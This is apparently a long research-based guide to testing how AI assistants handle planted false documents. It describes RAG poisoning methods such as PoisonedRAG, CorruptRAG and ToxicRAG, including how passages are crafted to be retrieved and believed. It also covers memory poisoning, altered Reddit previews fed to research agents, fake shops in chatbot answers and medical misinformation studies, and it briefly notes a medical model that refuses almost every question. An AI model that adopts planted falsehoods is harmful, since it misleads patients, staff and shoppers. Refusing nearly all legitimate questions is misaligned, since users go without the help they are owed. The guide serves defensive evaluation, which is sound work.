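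The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect, so the report also needs confidence intervals. The 95% interval for the adoption rate, by the Wilson method, is 2.3% to 6.9%. For the attributable effect, it is roughly 1.1 to 5.6 points. The hospital can be fairly sure that the false documents add wrong answers, but the increase could be about one per hundred or about five.

These calculations assume that the 300 questions are independent. Asking 30 questions with ten documents each would also produce 300 trials, but much less information, because errors on the same question tend to occur together. Amirshahi and colleagues tested 175 misleading documents on only 27 questions. Their 95% interval for GPT-5, from 36.0% to 50.9%, is about as wide as it would be for 175 independent trials, so it is probably too narrow. A safer method is to resample whole questions, as *Visible Reasoning Is Not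 a Universal Optimizer* (2026) does for code generation.

Results also vary from run to run. When the mechanics study repeated its 18 flawed problems, Claude Opus 5 rejected eight, down from nine, but its verdict changed on seven of the 18. Running each question three or more times would show which failures are consistent, though repeat runs should not be counted as additional questions.

When a study tests many models or prompts, some differences will look convincing by luck. The *Holm correction* adjusts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If the 0.006 above were the smallest of ten p-values, it would become about 0.06 and miss the usual 0.05 cutoff. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses this correction with exact McNemar tests to compare models on 1,664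 questions about patient records.

### When the test finds no failures

A test with no failures does not prove that the adoption rate is zero, just as a sample of 100 old briefs with no bad ones could still come from a collection in which 3% are bad. By the *rule of three*, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. That limit is 1% for 300 trials, and a tester would need about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

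Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often false documents enter the assistant's context. In the earlier example, hospital staff ask 10,000 questions a day, and 30 of those questions bring a false document into the context. At an adoption rate of 1%, the assistant would give about two wrong answers a week before any checking.

The check on the judge has the same limit. Suppose the judge marks 17 of 300 answers, and experts read a random 100 of the other 283 without finding a missed adoption. About six could still be hidden among the 183 unread answers, which is half the confirmed total of 12. With numbers this small, it makes sense for the experts to read every answer in the false-document arm.

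### Weighting errors by severity

A total count of errors gives a wrong journal title the same weight as a wrong dose. Allaf and Ozcan examined how this affects comparisons between models. They asked five models 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which mentioned something that doesn't exist, such as an invented treatment protocol. The falsehoods were in the questions and the models had no documents, but the scoring problem is the same.

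Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one unsupported element, but only 65 (13.0%) contained an error that the authors judged could change a patient's treatment. Most of the others had only lesser faults, mainly references the authors could not verify. The models' total error rates ranged from 73% to 100%, while their rates of treatment-changing errors ranged from 10% to 16%. After the Holm correction, no two models differed reliably in their rates of treatment-changing errors. A clinic that chose the model with the lowest total error rate would mostly be selecting for fewer and better references.

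The 13% is a rough figure. The authors assigned severity by type of error, and no outside clinician rated the individual answers. When they changed the threshold for serious, the total ranged from 2.1 to 7.9 times the serious count. The models may also differ more than the test could detect. Allaf and Ozcan calculate that 100 questions gave them only a 56% chance of detecting a real gap of six points, and that they would have needed about 130 for an 80% chance.

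Suppose assistant A repeats ten minor planted falsehoods and two severe ones, while assistant B repeats one minor and five severe. B makes half as many errors, but A is probably safer. If a severe error counts as ten minor ones, A scores 30 and B scores 51. The weight of ten is arbitrary, so the tester should also report minor and severe errors separately and set a limit on severe errors that applies however low the total score is.

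### How a test can mislead

Many published tests use situations that would rarely arise in practice. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that tried to mislead medical models or otherwise disturb their answers. Only 11 consistently used scenarios that a clinician might plausibly encounter. Even among the 19 studies that involved experts, only eight did so. The most common fault was a prompt that existed only to deceive, such as a request to explain why a wrong answer is right. Other studies replaced key medical terms with blanks or swapped a patient's gender for no clinical reason.

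The review judged plausibility by ordinary clinical practice, which is too strict a standard for security. Chang and colleagues count a test as implausible if it depends on deceptive intent, but real attackers intend to deceive. For a security test, a planted document is plausible if it looks like one the system would normally receive, such as a forged laboratory result in the usual format. Testing with a note full of obvious nonsense will probably make the assistant look safer than it is.

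Even with realistic documents, a test can give the wrong answer for other reasons.

- If the false document always comes first, the test may measure the effect of position. When Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, asked models to choose between a genuine and an altered guideline, the models picked whichever came first 72.7% of the time.
- If the model must choose one of two documents, it cannot reject both. In 8.5% of the failures that Omar and colleagues recorded, the model noted that neither guideline properly answered the question and then picked the altered one anyway. A fair test lets the model decline, ask for more information or recommend checking the original record.
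- If there is no true-document arm, an assistant that dismisses every document will get a perfect adoption rate.
- If the test used an older model, its rates may not apply to the current one. Allaf and Ozcan published their audit in September 2026, but one of their five models was a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. An organization should rerun its own test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the way documents enter the context.

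## Tests on document search, web search and tool-using assistants

Success rates in published attacks on general-purpose assistants range from almost zero to 99%. Much of that spread comes from how much true text the researchers let the model read alongside the falsehood and how much access they assumed the attacker had. Comparing a local adoption rate with a published one requires knowing both.

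### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

Later researchers often compare their work with *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025). The paper imagines an attacker who picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few passages to the corpus so that the model will give that answer. The attacker can't read the corpus or query the model and, in the harder version, knows nothing about the retrieval software either.

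- *Retrieval condition:* the system must rank the passage among the top k for the chosen question.
- *Generation condition:* the model must give the false answer when it reads the passage.

A poisoned passage has to be retrieved and has to lead the model to the false answer, and these requirements can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question will rank near the top but contains no answer, while a persuasive passage in different vocabulary may rank too low to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts, one that resembles the question and one that supports the false answer. A model wrote the second part, in about 30 words. The researchers then had a model answer the question from that text alone, and asked for a new version if the false answer didn't appear. On average, they needed fewer than three attempts.

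PoisonedRAG tested 100 questions on each of three document collections, which held 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages, and added five poisoned passages per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's chosen false answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Without the attack, it answered 70% to 83% correctly.

The comparison below uses the smallest corpus and shows what happens when a passage meets only one condition. In each row, there were five planted passages per question, and the system retrieved five passages.

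| What the planted passages contained | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100% | 3% |
| The false claim only | 48% | 69% |
| A command to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| Both parts | 96% | 97% |

The commands did worse than the two-part passages, at least partly because the system retrieved them less often. On the second corpus, where it retrieved nearly all of both kinds, commands succeeded 93% of the time and two-part passages 99%. The models tested date from around 2023. OpenAI now tells its models to disregard commands inside documents, which should lower the success rate in the third row but doesn't protect against the attacks in the second or fourth.

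The 96% in the last row deserves more attention than the 97% beside it. It means that, on average, 4.8 of the five passages the model read were false, so the model had almost no true text to compare them with. The millions of genuine passages in the corpus made little difference because they ranked below the planted ones, and almost none reached the model.

### A toy ranking

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant for the largest refund that staff can give without a manager's approval. The real limit is $500, but someone has planted two passages that give it as $5,000. The system keeps the three highest-scoring passages. The scores are invented for this example.

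| Passage | Similarity | Retrieved? | Limit it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAQ heading that repeats the question | 0.98 | Yes | None |
| Planted policy note, worded like the question | 0.95 | Yes | $5,000 |
| Current refund policy | 0.88 | Yes | $500 |
| Training guide for new staff | 0.84 | No | $500 |
| Planted memo, worded like a finance report | 0.71 | No | $5,000 |

The FAQ heading meets only the retrieval condition, and the memo meets only the generation condition. The policy note meets both, but the model also receives the current policy and can detect that the two limits differ. If the attacker adds two more notes that score 0.94 and 0.93, the current policy drops to fifth place. The model then receives the heading and two planted notes, which contain no conflicting limits.

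Keeping more passages would bring the current policy back but also let in more planted text. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* by testing all 432 combinations of seven settings. Raising the number of retrieved passages from two to five increased the chance of retrieving a poisoned one by about 9 percentage points.

The type of search mattered more. Compared with ordinary keyword search, a system that follows links between related documents was about 17 percentage points less likely to retrieve a poisoned passage, and vector search was about 4 points less likely. The planted passages repeated the question's key terms, which made them easier for keyword search to find, so the ranking might well change if an attacker wrote for a different kind of search.

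Adding a second, clean copy of the database pushed the highest-ranked poisoned passage down by about 1.7 places. Nearly all of that benefit disappeared when the researchers poisoned the second copy too. A company that mirrors its shared drive to a backup index would therefore gain little if the false file is copied too.

### A single passage presented as a correction

An attack that plants five passages per question is easy to notice. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that PoisonedRAG depends on outnumbering the correct passages. They checked 50 questions on an unpoisoned system and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the right answer, so five planted passages easily outnumber the correct ones. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants one passage, which describes the right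 answer as outdated and the false one as the latest finding. One version uses fixed wording, and in another a model rewrites the passage as ordinary prose.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *ToxicRAG* by planting a short invented history. The passage acknowledges the old answer, describes events that supposedly overturned it and names several authorities that supposedly agree. The researchers compared ToxicRAG with the earlier attacks and with AuthChain, which uses a chain of invented evidence and an appeal to authority. Each attack could plant only one passage per question. The ranges cover three sets of 100 questions and four small models.

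| Attack | Success with one passage |
|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 22% to 46% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 28% to 58% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten by a model | 55% to 77% |
| AuthChain | 53% to 83% |
| ToxicRAG | 61% to 91% |

PoisonedRAG did much worse here than in its original test, which supports the claim that it depends on the number of planted passages. On one question set, PoisonedRAG got a planted passage ranked first for 90% of questions and ToxicRAG for only 47%, yet ToxicRAG succeeded about twice as often or more with every model. Once a passage is in the context, how it presents the falsehood seems to matter more than its rank.

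The order of the top few attacks is less certain. Lu, Li and colleagues ran each test once, and nominally identical setups produced 88% in their main results and 71% in their comparison of retrieval models. That 17-point gap is larger than ToxicRAG's biggest lead over its best rival in any of the 12 combinations, which was 11 points.

The corpora were also tiny. The corpus that produced the highest figures held between 115 and 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so almost half of what the system retrieved was planted text, much of it written for other questions. Real document libraries have a far smaller share of false passages, and real systems usually run stronger models than those tested, which had at most 8 billion parameters.

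Lu, Li and colleagues say that their data can't settle why a correction persuades a model better than a flat statement. Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed CorruptRAG around what they describe as a tendency of models to trust recent information. A false correction probably also works because it gives the model a way to choose between two competing answers, which a flat falsehood doesn't. If the planted note in the refund example says that the limit rose from $500 to $5,000 in March, the genuine policy looks like the old version that the note describes, instead of contradicting it.

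Genuine corrections take the same form as the refund note, so an assistant can't reject every notice of a change. The assistant could tell whether the refund change happened from a trustworthy record of who issued the note and when, but not from the note's wording.

### Company assistants and stored memory

In these experiments, researchers controlled the whole system. Evidence from commercial products comes from demonstrations, in which researchers show that an attack can work, and incidents, in which someone outside the laboratory attempts an attack or suffers from one.

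In an early demonstration called ConfusedPilot, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin tested Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024, an assistant that answers from a company's own files. They showed that anyone who could save a file where Copilot would find it could plant false information, such as wrong sales figures. The false information could continue to affect answers for a time after the file was deleted, because the system kept stored copies. Some of the planted files also contained instructions to prefer them over other sources, so it is hard to know how well the false figures would have worked alone. Copilot has changed a great deal since then, and the test is now mainly of historical interest.

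In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported real attempts to manipulate AI assistants. Some companies had put buttons on their websites that offered to summarize the page with an AI assistant. Clicking the button opened the visitor's assistant with a prewritten request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 such requests from 31 companies in 14 industries. These were ordinary businesses promoting themselves, not criminal groups.

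In this kind of memory poisoning, an embedded instruction makes the assistant save a false or biased assertion as a note. In later conversations, the assistant loads the note as a fact about the user's preferences, and there is no longer a command for a filter to find. Microsoft counted attempts, not people who received worse advice. To measure the effect on advice, a tester would plant the note in one conversation, ask for a recommendation in a new one, and compare the answer with one from an assistant whose memory is clean. Clearing memory between trials is right for other tests but would hide the effect here.

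### Short comments on Reddit

An assistant that searches the web reads pages that strangers can edit. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied deep-research agents, which break a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. They collected 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription, choosing antivirus software and finding a restaurant. For each topic and agent, they identified the user-written page that the searches returned most often. Many of these pages were Reddit threads.

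The researchers' software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to the chosen page's short preview before the agent received it, so they posted nothing on the live web. The added words promoted something that doesn't exist. In one case, they promoted a Mexican restaurant near Austin, and the agent's report called it highly recommended and cited the Reddit thread.

The researchers tested three open-source agents, all running on GPT-4o mini.

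| Agent | Search returned the altered text | Report then named the invented item | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two and is the one to compare with other attacks on whole systems. The middle column is closer to an adoption rate. All the agents used the same underlying model, so the differences come from how each agent searches and selects text. OmniThink keeps only the three pieces of text closest in meaning to each part of its report, and the researchers credit this step with removing some of the planted words.

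Longer pages gave limited protection. When the agents read whole Reddit threads with about 130 words added at the end, the planted text was at most 4% of what they read. Their reports still named the invented item in 30% to 53% of the runs in which the search returned the planted text.

Results also varied by topic. When the search returned the altered text, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. Each figure comes from only a handful of questions. All the questions concerned things absent from the model's training data, so nothing it had learned contradicted the recommendation. The same rates may not hold for a false claim about a well-known drug or statute.

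The researchers only counted commercial agents' citations, because attacking the agents would have meant publishing false text where real people could find it. User-written pages made up 623 of the 5,157 references (12.1%) from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 3 of the 748 from OpenAI's Deep Research. OpenAI's agent looks less exposed, although it may have read user-written pages that it didn't cite.

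People already seem to be trying this. After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements acknowledged seeing such attempts and changed their rules. According to *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit* (Antipov, 2026), Reddit replied that it has long fought spam, bots and coordinated campaigns and may ask the owner of a suspicious account to confirm that a person runs it. These measures would do little to stop a person who posts one misleading sentence by hand.

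### Planted pages and fake shops

A whole web page can be more convincing than a comment. The search-marketing company Ahrefs invented a luxury brand called Xarumei, gave it a website, and tested what AI assistants would say about it. According to a repost of the company's article, two versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of 56 questions correctly in the first phase. Perplexity failed on about 40% of the questions, partly because it confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi.

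Ahrefs also planted a fake investigation on the blogging site Medium that contradicted the brand's official FAQ. According to Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Gemini, Grok, Google's AI Mode, Perplexity and Copilot all repeated the article's false founder and location as fact. Another model accepted none of the false claims, but it also never used the genuine website or FAQ, which is over-rejection.

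A company that sells tools for managing how brands appear in search ran this demonstration with a single invented brand. A new clinic or small law practice might lack the years of other coverage that an established firm would have to offset one hostile article.

Shoppers have also lost money to fake shop websites. In June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver found copies of two British retailers' websites, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, in ChatGPT's shopping results. According to TechSpot, the copies took orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details. Android Authority reports that Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and became part of Next. Customers were still searching for the shop after its own website had gone, which helps explain why it was a target.

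The fake shops contained false claims and apparently needed no instructions to the model. The same is true of a scam advertisement that a writer for the security company F-Secure described to ChatGPT. ChatGPT found the shop and repeated its story of a retirement sale, with a sweater reduced from $199 to $59.99 and only six left, though it also mentioned some bad reviews and recommended paying by credit card. A filter that removes instructions would have had nothing to remove from the shop's page.

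The largest published count comes from Podqi, a company that sells protection against counterfeits. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that about 9% of the answers included a risky site. The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. By question type, it was highest for questions about regional shops and international delivery, at 16%.

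Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that 57% of the answers that included a risky site recommended it, 34% included it without comment and 9% warned against it. Since about 9% of all answers included a risky site, the chatbots recommended one in about 5% of all answers.

Even that 5% reflects more than poisoned documents. Podqi's definition of risky includes abandoned web addresses that a scammer might later buy, and Antipov notes that the chatbots sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. The share of answers with a risky site also fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in the same month. The security firm Netcraft used a stricter definition, counting only links to sites that attackers control, and mostly asked about logging in to accounts. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI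 Summaries* reports such links in 1.7% of 2,905 answers. Neither company measured how many people followed the links.

### False results from databases and other agents

All these attacks used prose, which gives a model something to doubt, but a database often returns a value with no surrounding text. Suppose an AI purchasing agent looks up a supplier's unit price and receives $14.90 because somebody swapped two digits of $19.40. The agent will calculate the total correctly but recommend the wrong supplier. Both prices are plausible, so nothing in the result will reveal the error.

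The four-arm test also works here, with one value changed to another within the normal range. In the both-documents arm, the second source might be the supplier's last invoice, so the test shows whether the agent compares the two and reports the mismatch. An agent that never looks at the invoice will repeat the error however capable its model is. Omar and colleagues' medical experiment, which offered altered guidelines as tools, tests a related weakness, but there the model had text to judge.

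Assistants can also receive false text from other agents, which have their own goals. In 2025 Microsoft and Arizona State University built a simulated market in which 100 buyer agents and 300 seller agents traded with fake money. Sumsub (2025), an identity-verification company, reports that dishonest sellers easily misled the buyers with tactics such as fake reviews. When the buyers had many offers, they also tended to take the first one that seemed good enough. A seller could exploit this by answering quickly, without making any false statements. The OECD's incident monitor, in *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (2025), classes the study as research background because nobody was harmed.

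Cooperating agents can also pass on a falsehood. Co-STORM, one of the agents in the Reddit test, has several agents discuss a topic and save what they cite to a shared store of notes. Whenever a search returned the altered text, it entered that store. One citation by one agent was enough to make the text available for the final report. Agents that read the same notes aren't independent witnesses, so if five of them agree on a price from one source, their agreement doesn't confirm it.

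### Write access and advance knowledge

PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG all assume that the attacker can write to the corpus and knows which question someone will ask. A sceptic can fairly object that these advantages are unusual. An outsider would have neither advantage against a hospital's guideline library where one librarian loads every file.

On the open web, the first advantage is easy to get. Anyone can comment on Reddit, and Zou and colleagues cite an earlier conservative estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. With a company's own files, employees and the other party to a contract often have this advantage too (see the inventory of sources).

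The second advantage matters less than it seems, because knowing a question's topic is often enough. In the Reddit test, the researchers wrote the planted text after seeing four-fifths of each topic's questions. They held back the rest, and they didn't know what searches the agents would run. They relied on a few popular pages turning up repeatedly. For each of the three agents, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-written page that appeared for two or more questions.

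Broader questions made the attack harder. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov also simulated an attack on 460 varied questions about medical supplements, using Co-STORM and an invented compound.

| Questions to Co-STORM | Search returned the altered text | Report then named the invented item | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 narrow topics | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| 460 varied supplement questions | 21.5% | 46.5% | 10.0% |

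The attacker's uncertainty cut the chance of retrieval by almost two thirds but barely changed what happened after retrieval. The objection is therefore a good reason to lower the second factor in the risk calculation, the chance that the system retrieves the falsehood, but not to lower the adoption rate. In two of the original 11 topics, both about supplements, so few user-written pages recurred that the attack almost never reached the agents.

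Many business questions are also easy to predict. Staff will ask about refund limits, approved suppliers and notice periods, and the person who plants a false policy probably works in the same office. Honest mistakes can mislead staff without anyone predicting their questions. An outdated refund policy, for example, already uses the same words as staff questions about refunds.

### How 2026 models handle false and conflicting documents

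Most of the attack papers used models that were small or old when the papers appeared. Results from tests of recent products are more mixed and differ widely between models.

In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) had nine models do Christmas shopping in a total of 6,156 runs, with an obviously fake deal among the offers. The models bought it in 37% of the runs, but Claude Opus never did. If the runs were divided evenly, Opus had about 684 of them, and the other eight models bought the fake deal in about 42% of theirs. By the rule of three, 684 independent trials without a failure would put Opus's true rate below about 0.4%, but repeated runs with the same kind of bait aren't independent. The result is good evidence that Opus recognizes this deal, but weaker evidence that it would recognize a subtler one.

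News questions are a harder test because the falsehoods come from people who want others to believe them. In July 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. They asked each chatbot two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots rejected the stories about three quarters of the time.

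The chatbots also left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, but the short AI summaries above search results did so more often than those pages. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories they covered, while Google's debunked most. A company that uses a search engine's summaries as a cheap tool for its agent may therefore be giving the agent worse evidence than the links underneath would.

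Some of the failures included a warning that came too late to help. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR didn't count such answers as successful. Counting any caveat as a correct rejection would lower the adoption rate for the same answers, so the rubric should specify how early and clear a warning must be.

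The other documents in the context seem to matter as much as the model. In NPR's test, Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. A search can usually find fact-checks of the famous falsehoods used in such tests. GPT-5 had no fact-checks to draw on in Amirshahi and colleagues' health test, where one false document written by a model nearly always kept it from giving the right answer.

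Private advice is often closer to the second situation. Newspapers don't fact-check a company's refund limit, and the correct figure may exist in only one file. Even a model that did well on propaganda would have nothing to compare a false policy note with unless the system also retrieved the genuine policy. The tester should therefore report results for the false document alone separately from results for both documents together, and measure how often the live system retrieves a second source.

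## Tests in medicine

A hospital can compare its assistant's adoption rate with figures from medical studies, but those figures don't all measure the same thing. Some researchers asked a model to judge a false document, some made it choose between a false document and a genuine one, and others scored the advice it gave. A model can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another.

### Judging a false recommendation

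The largest test is the Mount Sinai study behind the cold-milk example, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in February 2026. Besides the altered discharge notes, the study used 140 false health claims that physicians picked from more than 760 posts on two public forums, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*. Mount Sinai says a third set held 300 short cases that physicians wrote and validated. The models had to judge each text rather than give advice.

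The hospital's press release gives nine models and more than a million prompts. The journal gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, and The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation* repeats those figures. The models answered 158,000 neutral prompts, or 7,900 each. The researchers also put every case in ten other wordings and, as Science-Based Medicine explains, asked two questions each time. Multiplying 158,000 by 11 wordings and 2 questions gives about 3.48 million, close to the journal's total.

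With the neutral wording, the models accepted the falsehood in 50,108 of the 158,000 prompts (31.7%), according to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. That average combines 46.1% for altered discharge notes, 8.9% for Reddit material, and a rate for invented cases that the published summaries describe only as low. If that rate was close to the Reddit rate, the notes made up about 60% of the prompts, because 0.6 × 46.1 + 0.4 × 8.9 is about 31. The overall average therefore depends on the mix of texts the researchers included, and 46.1% is the more relevant figure for a hospital whose assistant reads mostly clinical notes.

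Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) quotes the study's co-leader, Eyal Klang, as concluding that how a claim is written matters more to these models than whether it is correct. The gap between discharge notes and Reddit posts doesn't establish this, because the two sets contained different falsehoods. The Reddit claims included a rectal use of garlic. The notes included advice to dissolve a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients and to avoid citrus before laboratory tests, which would sound plausible anywhere. To isolate the effect of style, researchers would have to put the same claim in both a discharge note and a forum post.

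The ten other wordings are a better test of the effect of language, because the medical claim stayed the same and only the question around it changed. Each added a familiar kind of bad argument.

| Wording of the question | Falsehoods accepted |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.7% |
| Many people support the claim | 11.9% |
| Ignoring the advice could have serious consequences | 34% |
| A senior clinician endorses the claim | 35% |

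No other wording raised the overall rate. The appeal to popularity probably lowered acceptance because models have learned to associate such phrases with weak arguments. The clinician's endorsement raised acceptance by only about 3 percentage points on average, far less than the 37-point gap between discharge notes and Reddit posts. It raised acceptance for the discharge notes and the invented cases but made little difference to the Reddit claims.

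In practice, the endorsement would come from the person asking. A junior doctor who mentions that the consultant has already approved a plan may get a slightly less critical answer than one who pastes in only the plan.

Some of the low acceptance rates may come from models objecting by reflex rather than from medical knowledge. Science-Based Medicine reports that models also flagged logical fallacies in up to 62% of the neutral prompts, which were not written to contain any. One medical model, MediPhi, would rank first on acceptance rate alone because it accepted none of the falsehoods, but Dennstädt explains that it refused to answer almost everything.

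### Choosing between a genuine guideline and an altered one

Some of the same researchers then tested whether models could pick the genuine version when given both. Omar and colleagues wrote 500 cases set in emergency departments and hospital wards, covering 12 fields of medicine. One physician reviewed them all, and a second checked a random fifth. For each case, the model received a clinical question and two guideline excerpts, presented as the results of two tools, and had to choose the more trustworthy excerpt. One excerpt was authentic, and the other contained a single harmful or suspicious change.

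The 21 models made 10,500 choices in total. They picked the sham in 4,266 of them, or 40.6%, which is only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The order of the two excerpts had a larger effect than the choice of model. The researchers randomized it, and accuracy was 36.7% when the sham came first and 82.3% when it came second. A simple model of the choice helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose that in a share b of the trials the model picks the first excerpt whatever it contains, and that in the rest it picks the authentic one with probability c. Then:

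accuracy with the sham second = b + (1 − b)c = 0.823

accuracy with the sham first = (1 − b)c = 0.367

Subtracting the second line from the first gives b ≈ 0.46, and c is then about 0.67. On this reading, position alone decided nearly half of the choices. In the rest, the models used the content and were right about two thirds of the time. Real models surely don't separate the two so neatly, but the calculation shows that an overall accuracy of 59.4% can somewhat understate their ability to judge content.

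Every model favored the first excerpt. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose it 63.8% of the time and GPT-4o mini 95.6% of the time, so GPT-4o mini hardly used the content.

This matters for RAG because many systems present passages in order of search score. A planted passage that ranks first would then have an advantage beyond being retrieved. Reversing the order would only move the advantage to another passage. A tester can detect the problem by running each question in both orders and counting how often the answer changes.

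The models' explanations suggest that many did not compare the two texts closely. In 67.2% of the wrong choices, the model described the excerpts as identical or equivalent, although one might lack a safety warning found in the other. In another 17.6%, it gave the order of the excerpts as its reason. In 6.7%, it treated the suspicious change as a strength, for example by describing a made-up citation as additional evidence. The same group had earlier found that models often accept invented clinical details in a prompt.

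The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether their choices were correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.75 for correct choices and 0.65 for wrong ones. Only two of the 21 models were significantly more confident when they were right.

### Which changes models miss

Omar and colleagues altered guidelines in ten ways. Models followed the sham guideline most often when it lacked a drug warning, at 61.7%. The rate was 54.9% both when it lacked allergy information and when it violated a contraindication (a reason not to give a drug), and 54.2% when it contained a wrong dose. The rate fell to 39.3% when it contained a made-up citation and 11.9% when a label marked it as archived.

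These category rates are approximate, because the trials behind them add up to 12,002 instead of 10,500, and the failures add up to 5,616 instead of 4,266. The paper doesn't explain the differences. Each sham went to 21 models, so the number of trials in each category should be a multiple of 21, but none of the ten numbers is.

This may be because the researchers counted some trials in more than one category. The categories contain 1,502 extra trials and 1,350 extra failures, so about nine in ten of the extra trials were failures. If the extra trials are duplicates, the published category rates are too high. The last column of the table shows what the rates would be if all the extra trials were duplicated failures.

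| Change to the guideline | Planned trials | Reported trials | Reported rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety information removed or altered | 4,410 | 5,332 | 56.0% | 46.8% |
| Patient group, logic or endorsement altered | 2,940 | 3,198 | 47.2% | 42.5% |
| Embedded instruction added | 1,260 | 1,427 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Citation or version label altered | 1,890 | 2,045 | 24.4% | 18.2% |

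The models still did much better on citations and version labels than on safety information. Even if every failure reported in the last row was genuine, they would have failed at most 26.4% of the planned trials in that row. Most of this advantage comes from the archived label, as models missed made-up citations (39.3%) almost as often as reversed recommendations (44.2%). The evidence that safety changes are harder to catch than other content changes is weaker, because that gap shrinks from about nine points to four.

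Still, the broad pattern makes sense. The word "archived" is visible evidence that a document may be out of date, and a model can detect it without medical knowledge, whereas a missing warning leaves no such evidence. If someone deletes the sentence about sulfa allergy from a guideline that recommends the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, every remaining sentence is still true. To detect the omission, a model must either recall that the warning belongs there or compare the text with a complete copy. In this experiment, the models often missed the difference even when given the complete copy.

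A changed dose is visible but looks like any other number. Catching it requires knowledge of the usual dose and of whether this patient's age or kidney function calls for a different one. GPT-4.1 rejected 98% of the archived versions and 92.5% of the made-up citations, but it had no advantage on changes of meaning. DeepSeek Reasoner was the most accurate model overall, at 78.2%, but still chose the sham more than half the time when a warning was missing or a dose was wrong.

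A hospital's own test should therefore include deletions, which need a different scoring rule. A deletion leaves no false sentence for the assistant to repeat, so a judge that looks only for repeated falsehoods will pass every answer. For the sulfa example, the rubric should count an answer as safe only if it mentions the allergy or recommends a different drug.

### When the model has only a false document

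The sham-guideline experiment always offered a genuine alternative, whereas the health-question test by Amirshahi and colleagues supplied only one document at a time. The test covered six models and used the 27 general questions plus 22 on COVID-19. Some of the false documents were misleading pages written by people, and the rest were of six kinds generated by a model. The table shows how often GPT-5 answered neutrally worded questions correctly.

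| Document supplied | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 86.3% |
| Helpful page | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Misleading page by people | 43.4% | 80.2% |
| Misleading page rewritten by a model | 55.9% | 90.7% |
| Helpful page with its facts reversed | 37.1% | 82.9% |
| New page modeled on misleading ones about the same question | 6.5% | 59.1% |
| Page written from scratch for the wrong answer | 2.6% | 31.1% |

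An ordinary misleading page barely affected GPT-5's answers about COVID-19 but roughly halved its accuracy on other health questions. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models harder on COVID-19 misinformation. The models may also have read far more corrections of COVID-19 myths than of the claims in the other questions, such as duct tape for warts or toothpaste for pimples. Either explanation would mean that a test built from famous myths makes a model look safer than it is.

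For all six models, rewriting a misleading page made it less harmful, and a page written from scratch did the most harm. Given such a page, no model answered more than 5% of the neutral questions in the general set correctly. The researchers think the rewritten pages kept weaknesses from the originals, whereas a new page could be fluent and cover the subject fully.

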